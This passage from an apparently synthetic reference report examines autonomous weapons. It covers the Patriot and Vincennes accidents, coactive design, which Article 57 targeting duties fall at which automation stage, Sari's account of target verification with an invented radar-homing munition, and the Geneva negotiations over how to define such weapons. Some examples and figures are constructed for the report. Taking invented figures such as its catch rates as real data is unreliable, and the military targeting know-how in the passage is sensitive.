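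The faults that led to the launch also made it harder to stop. The ship's IFF equipment and its data link with other units had been failing for weeks, and the sailors on duty did not know the IFF was not working. They also believed all friendly aircraft had landed. Anyone who reconsidered the launch with the same screens and belief would probably have reached the same conclusion. The legal officer and the aircrews had better information, but calls to cease fire were ignored or not heard.

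An abort is therefore most useful when the person who can order it has a separate source of information, enough time, and practice in stopping an attack. A crew guiding a slow drone toward a parked truck may have all three. For a missile interceptor that flies for 20 seconds, a designer should count the abort as a safeguard only after crews have received a late warning in exercises and acted on it. Even after a clear warning, crews may hesitate, because they could die if they abort and the target is a real missile.

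### Mapping dependencies instead of levels

Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues, who study cooperation between people and robots, would trace these accidents to a mistake in how designers think. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (2011), they observed that most approaches to human-robot cooperation rely on levels of autonomy, both to measure machines and to divide up the work. They argued that designers should instead focus on interdependence, meaning what people and machines need from each other when they work on the same job. Johnson, Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich developed this argument in 2018, in the special issue on levels of automation that Kaber opened.

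In coactive design, the designer takes each task in a job and asks who could do it, who could help, and what each would need from the other. A person working with a machine may need to observe what it is doing, predict what it will do next, and direct it. Giving the machine more work does not remove these needs and may increase them, because the person who used to do the task now has to find out how it is going.

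The accidents strongly support this argument. The officer who ordered the launchers to ready could direct the Patriot batteries but could not predict what they would do. The captain of the Vincennes needed other people to tell him whether the aircraft was climbing. A stage profile shows neither the officer's need to predict nor the captain's need for information, and a different set of letters would not have revealed them.

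One way to answer the objection is to add a record for each link between stages. The entries below are this reference's proposal, each with an example of why it would have mattered.

| Entry | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Content | What one stage passes on, and what it leaves out | The Patriot crew saw a missile symbol for an aircraft |
| Shared causes | Any single fault that could mislead both a stage and the people checking it | The Tornado's silent transponder |
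| Effect of an order | What the machine will do in response, in each mode | "Ready" led to a launch in automatic mode |
| Capacity | How many cases arrive, and how long people have for each | Up to 50 tracks, with about a minute to decide on one |
| Way back | How a warning reaches someone who can stop the attack | Nearly five minutes without an order on the Gettysburg |

These records would resolve much of the objection for anyone who wants to trace how a mistake passes through a weapon. They would also show where two apparent safeguards depend on the same equipment. The grades can help decide which links to record first. If analysis has a D, the most urgent link to record is the one that carries its conclusions to whoever or whatever chooses the target.

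Links between the four stages do not cover every dependency. The Tornado followed the published speed and height for returning to its base. The Ministry of Defence says the aircraft might have taken a different route if the planners who wrote those procedures had considered where the Patriot batteries were. They did not work at any stage of the battery's attack, so a map that began with the battery's profile would probably leave them out. Johnson, Bradshaw and Feltovich's method has a better chance of including them, because analysts using it start with the whole job and ask who else has to contribute.

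Complete maps quickly become large. If each of the four stages involves one person and one machine, there are eight participants and 56 possible one-way links between them. Most will not matter, but somebody has to decide which do. A map also doesn't show how often a link fails. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a 1985 complaint that methods for dividing work between people and machines would need large amounts of human performance data, calibrated to each new design. An armed force would need similar data to replace the invented catch rates in this section with real ones.

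Johnson, Bradshaw and Feltovich are probably right that designers of a new weapon should work out dependencies first, since choosing a grade early may determine who needs what before anyone has considered the question. Adding links afterward would record the resulting problems but not necessarily fix them. For describing an existing weapon, a stage profile with a few well-chosen links is more practical than a complete map, as long as the person choosing the links also looks outside the weapon's own crew.

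## Which legal duties fall at which stage

A stage profile records which work people can check and stop, and the law of war requires some of those checks. The law's most detailed rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and mainly governs wars between states. The treaty does not mention autonomy. It puts duties on people who plan or decide on an attack, who have usually known what they were about to attack. An officer who launches a munition against any radar of a certain model does not know which radar it will attack, so some duties may still be unmet when the munition is launched.

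### Five duties, stage by stage

The principle of distinction limits attacks to military objectives. Under Article 52, an object qualifies if it contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying it would offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A tank qualifies by its nature, but a school qualifies only if, for example, soldiers are firing from it. The information acquisition and analysis stages establish these facts, and the choice to treat the object as a target falls in the decision selection stage.

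Target verification is the Article 57 duty to do everything feasible to check that a target is lawful. A gunner who fires at a shape in the fog and happens to hit a tank has attacked a military objective without verifying it. A crew that makes every feasible check and still hits a bus may have met the duty, because the treaty does not require the checks to succeed. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, recounts that governments considered an absolute duty to ensure that targets were military unrealistic and rejected it. Working out what an object is belongs to the analysis stage. Judging whether the remaining doubt is acceptable belongs to decision selection, because it depends on how bad a mistake would be.

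Proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the direct military advantage. Estimating how many people are in a building and how many would die is part of analysis. No formula converts deaths into military advantage, so comparing them is a value judgment, which belongs to decision selection.

The duty on choice of means requires feasible precautions to minimize civilian harm, such as using a smaller bomb or attacking an office at night. People usually make these choices before activating the weapon. When several targets offer a similar military advantage, a related rule requires the attacker to choose the one that endangers civilians least. Suppose the Plover, the invented radar-homing munition graded earlier, detects one radar on an empty headland and another in a fishing village. If the two are equally valuable, the rule requires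 choosing the one on the headland, but the Plover's software picks the stronger signal, even if it comes from the village.

Finally, people have to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. Nobody can fulfil this duty in advance, because it depends on new information. If decision selection and action implementation are both graded D, nobody can stop the attack. That alone does not make the weapon unlawful, since nobody can recall an artillery shell either, but the earlier checks then have to be good enough on their own. The Harpy breaks off if the radar it is attacking stops transmitting, but not if civilians are at risk. It would keep diving at an active radar even if a school bus pulled up beside it.

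| Duty | Stages that supply the facts | Stage that makes the judgment | Can people complete it before activation if they chose the specific target? | If they chose only a class of targets? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Acquisition and analysis | Decision selection | Largely | Only for the class |
| Target verification | Acquisition and analysis | Analysis and decision selection | Largely, if the information stays current | Partly |
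| Proportionality | Acquisition and analysis | Decision selection | Largely | Disputed |
| Choice of means | Acquisition and analysis | Decision selection | Largely | Partly |
| Cancelling or suspending | Acquisition and analysis during the attack | Decision selection, or action implementation after commitment | No | No |

These rules mainly concern attacks that could harm civilians on land. For operations at sea or in the air, a separate clause of Article 57 requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses. A ship's Phalanx gun firing at an aircraft over open water would fall mainly under that clause.

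### States outside the treaty

Several countries that make or use the weapons graded earlier have not joined the protocol. The United States signed it but never ratified it, and Israel, Turkey, India, Pakistan, Iran and Azerbaijan are not parties either. They are bound instead by customary law, which arises when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it.

A 2005 Red Cross study lists target verification as Rule 16 of customary law and includes rules for the other four duties. The US government criticized the study's methods, but it accepts distinction and proportionality as binding and tells its forces to take feasible precautions. Sari notes that the first such precaution in the Pentagon's Law of War Manual is to review how accurate and reliable the information about a target is. Israel's Supreme Court applied a strict version of the duty to verify targets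 in a 2006 case on targeted killings, requiring the army to have thoroughly verified information about a civilian's identity and activity before attacking that person for taking part in hostilities.

States disagree more about how much doubt is acceptable than about whether the duty exists. According to Sari, Norway allows an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, while France and Spain require reasonable certainty. Britain rules out an attack only when there is "substantial doubt". The United States requires a good-faith belief that does not rest on speculation. The detector described earlier was right in 49 percent of its alerts where targets were rare and in 92 percent where they were common. Acting on an unchecked alert would therefore fail Norway's test where targets were rare but pass it where they were common, even though the stage profile is the same in both places.

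### How a pool of candidates becomes one target

Whether an officer must finish verifying a target before launching an autonomous weapon depends on what target selection involves. Sari, a law professor at Exeter, argues that selection involves more than one choice. In NATO's process for planned attacks, staff repeatedly apply political, military, intelligence and legal criteria to narrow a pool of candidate targets.

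Suppose NATO's governing council authorizes attacks on air defenses but not on power stations. Intelligence staff find 60 possible air-defense sites. Twenty are decoys or abandoned, and lawyers restrict another 10 that are too close to hospitals. The commander has enough aircraft for only 12 of the remaining 30. The pilots find one of the 12 sites empty, which leaves 11 targets. People and software can share the work at every step, but Sari finds no existing system that automates the whole sequence.

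He divides target verification in a similar way, into four elements:

- Information gathering is collecting evidence about the object and its surroundings.
- Reliability assessment is judging how far to trust that evidence.
- Legal characterization is deciding whether the object meets the definition of a military objective.
- Individuation is confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that the other checks were about.

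No single step in NATO's process covers all four.

| Step | What it adds to verification | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | The first information | Whether the object is military |
| Target development | More information and early legal advice | A formal legal judgment |
| Quality control | Reliability assessment | A formal legal judgment |
| Validation | Legal characterization | A check of the real object, because staff are judging a file |
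| Commander's approval | Confirmation of the legal judgment | A check that the object is still there and unchanged |
| Positive identification | Individuation | Nothing, if the earlier information is still current |

For targets that appear at short notice, the same work is done in minutes. The find and fix steps gather information, tracking ensures that the target is still the one singled out, and the legal judgment comes in the target step.

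Sari's main legal claim is that the duty applies to the specific object, not to its class. Knowing that rocket launchers are military objectives does not establish that the object a sensor has detected is a launcher rather than a lorry. The treaty refers to "the objectives to be attacked", and courts have read the rules in the same way. When an international tribunal examined the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, the judges looked for credible intelligence about specific targets and found none. The defense's suggestion that enemy forces might have been somewhere inside the walls was not enough.

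The duty to verify the target also continues until the attack. British doctrine gives the example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a military objective once the unit has moved out. Sari concludes that if a weapon picks its own target, nobody can complete verification at activation, because there is not yet a specific object to verify.

### A weapon activated against a class of radars

The Plover is a convenient test case because an officer approved only a class of radars in a bounded area and left the choice of a specific radar to the software.

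| Element | Before activation | After activation |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | A drone records signals, and staff study the radar model | The Plover's receiver scans the area |
| Reliability assessment | Engineers build the signal library and set how close a match has to be | Software compares each signal with the library |
| Legal characterization | The officer decides that radars of this model are military objectives | None |
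| Individuation | None, because there is no specific object | Software concludes that this transmitter is one of those radars |

Sari divides the work the same way for the Harpy. He considers the machine's share modest because the hostile signal it detects also defines the class of targets. He contrasts the Harpy with a hypothetical version of the SPICE-250, an Israeli bomb that recognizes targets in camera images. In standard use, an operator assigns the bomb a target before release. Sari's version would search an area for both air-defense vehicles and self-propelled guns, then rank what it finds.

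The imagined SPICE-250 would do more of the verifying than the Harpy. It would rely on learned visual features that are only a proxy for the legally relevant facts, so it could mistake a civilian truck with the right outline for a target. It would also have to track its chosen vehicle until impact to confirm that it was still the same one. If it could adjust its own target profile, it might change the officer's legal judgment instead of applying it. If nobody could intervene, both weapons would get a D at every stage, so the grades would not show this legal difference.

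Sari's claim that the operator completes the legal characterization in advance may be too broad. An air-defense radar that is transmitting in wartime is almost certainly a military objective, so the operator can characterize the whole class in advance. But a covered truck may carry ammunition one day and flour the next. Its status depends on its use, and Article 52 refers to the circumstances at the time. Confirming that an object is a covered truck does not establish whether it is a military objective, so an officer should not activate a weapon against that class unless the area contains no civilian trucks.

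### What stays open after activation

Proportionality is harder still to settle early, because it depends on what is near the target. Suppose the Plover's area contains ten radars of the chosen model. Eight are in open country, where a strike would probably harm no civilians. The other two are beside houses, where each strike would be expected to kill five civilians. The average is one expected death per strike. If the commander considers one death acceptable for a radar but five excessive, the average makes the launch look lawful, even though two of the ten possible strikes would be unlawful.

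In a 2026 paper that Sari discusses, the Red Cross maintains that people cannot delegate legal assessments to machines. On this view, the user has to make them at activation, for every possible strike, across the whole area and time in which the weapon is active. The commander therefore has to move the boundary away from the houses or keep the Plover on the ground. The Red Cross's proposed limits on targets, area and duration would make such advance assessments realistic.

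Sari thinks this gets the timing wrong. He thinks the proportionality rule applies only once there is a specific target, which is after activation. He also argues, against the Red Cross, that if only people may make legal assessments, no autonomous weapon could be lawful, because nobody can assess an object that the weapon has not yet chosen. Some scholars accept that conclusion, but the Red Cross and most governments do not. Sari would therefore drop the claim that legal assessments can never be delegated.

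The dilemma is weaker for small areas. If scouts have watched a patch of desert and established that every radar there belongs to the enemy and that nobody lives nearby, the officer has in effect checked every object the Plover could hit. It then matters little that the officer doesn't know which one it will hit, unless something new arrives during the flight. The dilemma is much stronger in a 50-by-50-kilometer region with an airport, because nobody could check everything there. So the two positions differ least about weapons with tight limits.

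The dispute also depends on when an attack begins, which is unsettled. The Red Cross says it begins when the weapon is activated. Other lawyers say it begins when the weapon selects a target or releases force. If every strike by a long-flying munition is a separate attack, each needs its own precautions, so the judgment made at launch cannot cover them all.

Sari describes three ways to handle the duties that remain:

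- The weapon can send its information to a person who makes the judgment, which slows the attack.
- The weapon can weigh proportionality itself, but he accepts that current AI is not capable of this.
- The weapon can break off whenever it detects a risk to civilians. This makes it much less useful, and it is difficult to avoid all damage to civilian property.

The Plover's crew gets a position and 15 seconds. That might be enough if their screen showed nearby villages, but not if they had to look up the coordinates.

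On Sari's reading, Article 57 does not require a person to do every part of the verification. The duty rests on people, but they may use instruments to fulfil it. Other things being equal, a person has to take part if they could feasibly check a target more reliably than the machine. If human checking would take so long that the military advantage disappeared, the machine could do all four elements, provided it was accurate enough and the benefit outweighed the likely harm to civilians. Critics reply that "those who plan or decide" are human beings, and that the phrase requires human judgment, not just human responsibility.

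The text allows either reading. Sari's reading is easier to reconcile with weapons that armed forces already use, but it depends heavily on evidence that the machine is accurate enough. A commander who relied on it would therefore need a test record, not just a manufacturer's assurance.

### Where the legal weight lies

The Red Cross focuses its legal analysis mostly on the critical functions of selecting and attacking targets. In *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, Merel Ekelhof (2018) considers the whole targeting process, drawing on targeting courses and exercises she attended and conversations with more than 50 practitioners. She notes that selection begins when political leaders approve types of target, before military planning has properly started. She estimates that intelligence personnel do 85 to 90 percent of targeting. A debate about weapons alone would leave out most of that work,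 so she recommends discussing "autonomous targeting" instead.

Mark Roorda, a Dutch marine and legal scholar, reaches a similar conclusion in the NATO volume that Williams and Scharre edited. He argues that the effect of a decision to attack must comply with the law, but that no rule requires the weapon itself to distinguish civilians or calculate proportionality. People therefore have to judge when and how to use a particular weapon, given its abilities and the conditions at the time.

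The United States also places the duties on people, not weapons. The Pentagon's directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Engineers, senior reviewers, commanders and operators can exercise that judgment at different points, including well before activation. The standard can therefore apply to very different weapons, but "appropriate" does not specify who has to check what.

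These views would lead to different investigations of the Plover. The Red Cross would focus on whether the officer could foresee the effects of every possible dive. Ekelhof would also examine how intelligence staff chose this radar model and what they left off the list. Roorda would look at whether an officer who knew the Plover's limits should have used it on that coast. An American review would also examine the Plover's design, testing and training.

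The process view explains a planned air strike well, because people settle nearly everything before the pilot takes off. It is less reassuring for a weapon that makes the final identification, because careful decisions at headquarters cannot establish that the transmitter ahead is the right one. Ekelhof does not claim that they can. She says that autonomous technology could increase human control by improving people's understanding of a situation, or reduce it to an unacceptable degree. Sari starts from much the same view of targeting but gives more weight to the last step. That seems right for verification, though the early steps matter more for choosing a target class.

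### Software that recommends targets

Software that does not fire weapons can carry out most elements of verification. Israel's Habsora system, for example, reportedly compares phone, imagery and location data, and can check whether a flagged phone number is at a particular address before it alerts an analyst. These steps are information gathering and part of reliability assessment.

In their 2025 comparison for SIPRI, Blanchard and Bruun found that autonomous weapons work only while a mission is under way, whereas decision-support systems can also influence several earlier phases. Both raise the question of how far people may rely on a machine to meet their legal duties. The concern with an autonomous weapon is whether its user can foresee and control what it does, while the concern with decision support is whether people rely on the software so heavily in their legal assessments that they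 become passive approvers.

Suppose an army uses the same classifier in a munition and in headquarters software. The munition dives at a vehicle once the classifier labels it. At headquarters, an officer approves a strike based on the same label, with ten seconds to decide and no image of the vehicle. The duties of verification and proportionality apply in both cases. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I also requires states to review new weapons, means and methods of warfare, but it is debatable whether these include advisory software. Definitions of autonomous weapons exclude the headquarters software because it does not engage targets. The analysis stage still gets a D in both cases because nobody can check the label in time.

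Blanchard and Bruun set out three options for governments: add decision support to the talks on autonomous weapons, start separate talks, or take no specific approach. They think the similarities and differences between decision support and autonomous weapons could justify any of these. Adding decision support to the weapons talks would be efficient where both raise the same concern, as with the shared classifier, but it would greatly widen a subject that negotiators have struggled for years to define.

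### What "and" and "or" do to the definition

A group of government experts has been debating that definition in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons. The group's 2026 report, which Lundgren and Wood quote, defines lethal autonomous weapons by three abilities: "identifying, selecting, and engaging a target". The "and" means a system must be able to do all three without its operator stepping in. It must also be able to engage targets in a way that kills people.

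Earlier texts were looser. In 2019 the group referred to autonomy in "identification, selection or engagement", and a draft of November 2024 had "identify and/or select, and engage". To compare these wordings, this report treats identifying as analysis, selecting as decision selection and engaging as action implementation, and assumes that a machine performs a function without intervention if its grade for that function is C or D. The mapping is constructed for this comparison, and it treats each phrase as if it were a complete definition.

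| System and mode | "Or" (2019) | "And/or" (2024) | "And" (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Phalanx, automatic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Patriot, with approval | Yes | Yes | No |
| Small drone, locked on, radio lost | Yes | Yes | No |
| Headquarters software and crewed aircraft | Yes | No | No |

Of the 256 possible profiles, 224 would meet the definition if it used "or", 96 if it used "and/or" and 32 if it used "and". Supporters of "and" want the definition to exclude existing homing missiles, which forces can already use lawfully. Opponents fear that if a person who approves whatever the machine proposes counts as selecting the target, a manufacturer could take a weapon out of the definition by adding an approval button. Under the grades used here, adding that button changes the grade for decisions from C to B, even if the person pressing it cannot check anything.

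The word "can" may limit this loophole. A Phalanx in approval mode can still identify, select and engage targets by itself if the crew switches it to automatic mode, so it might qualify in either mode, but a weapon with no automatic mode would not.

Delegates also disagree on what "identify" means. Sari finds five uses of the word in the Geneva talks: detecting something's presence, confirming a target that a person has already chosen, matching an object to a target profile, drawing up that profile beforehand, and classifying an object as a lawful target. If identifying means only detecting, it belongs to acquisition, and many more weapons can do it. If it means making a legal judgment, even the Harpy might not count as identifying its targets, because people decide in advance that hostile radars are lawful targets.

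In May 2025 the drafters removed "identify" on the understanding that "select" included it. Some governments objected that these were separate steps, the Red Cross proposed putting the word back, and by December it had returned. The June 2026 draft also contains two clarifications, first added in December 2025 and March 2026. Under these, a weapon can count as autonomous even if people set the characteristics of its targets, but not if they determine the specific target or group of targets. So the small drone would be outside the definition even with "and/or", because its pilot marked the vehicle.

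Sari would remove "identify" again, define selection broadly, and ask which parts people perform and which parts machines perform. That would avoid some odd results, such as a definition that depends on whether staff call a task identification or selection. The button problem would remain, because states would still have to agree on when a person has really determined a target. One possible test is whether that person could have checked the evidence and chosen differently in the time available. Passing it would require at least a C for analysis as well as a B for decisions.

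Lundgren and Wood think the agreed definition is still far too broad. A system that attacks only equipment can cause deaths if debris from its target falls on an inhabited area, so the words about loss of life exclude few systems.

### The mandate for 2028

In November 2026, a review conference of the same convention gave the expert group two years to draw up an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. According to the Turkish outlet Anews, the conference left the instrument's legal nature open. The group may recommend a binding protocol, but the mandate does not commit states to negotiating one.

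The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, nevertheless called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said one was still possible. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one. It pointed out that 163 states had called for negotiations in a resolution that a UN General Assembly committee approved the month before. The Red Cross wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, with restrictions on the rest.

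The June draft requires that armed forces use these weapons only in accordance with the law of war and that people keep an appropriate level of judgment and control, though not constant direct control. One clause also calls for "assessment of legal obligations by a human". As Sari points out, this could mean that a person has to make every legal assessment, or only that a person has to be responsible for assessments that a machine helped to make. The first reading would require the Plover's officer to settle the legality of every possible dive before launch. The second would allow the software to confirm the target in flight, as long as a person remained responsible for relying on it.
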